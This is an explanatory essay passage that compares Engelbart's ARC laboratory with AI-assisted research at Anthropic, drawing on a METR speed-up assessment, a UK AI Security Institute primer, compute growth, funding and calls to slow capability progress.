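In 1962 Engelbart expected any real progress to be obvious to everyone in his laboratory. Anthropic's staff feel that they work faster, but after eleven weeks with the company's data, METR still could not say with confidence whether progress was 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before. Engelbart's laboratory, ARC, had no capability index and at most a few dozen people, so it could have become 50% faster without being able to prove it.

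AI companies are the first users of their own models, so the bootstrapping loop can run before outsiders adopt anything. ARC was in the same position with NLS until it took on ARPANET's users. Anthropic also lacks some of ARC's other problems. ARC's best programmers left for Xerox, whereas Anthropic has been hiring so fast that one researcher called hiring probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

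People still do part of the research at AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026, says that AI agents at these companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects AI also proposes and tests its own ideas, but people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. METR did not find this process fully automated at Anthropic. The primer also warns that faster progress could outpace efforts to test models and make them safe well before the process is fully automated.

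Anthropic still gets its money and chips from outside. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year. On Greenblatt's formula, this adds as much to progress as making every researcher about 2.5 times as fast. If the supply of chips stopped growing, Anthropic would lose a large part of its progress even if its models kept getting better at research. Anthropic also has to pay for the chips. When METR published its assessment, the company was preparing a public share offering that could be the largest ever, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic can turn to far more customers and investors than ARC had sponsors, but they also want a return.

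The company's leaders could also decide to slow down. In September 2026, while METR was still collecting its data, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up.
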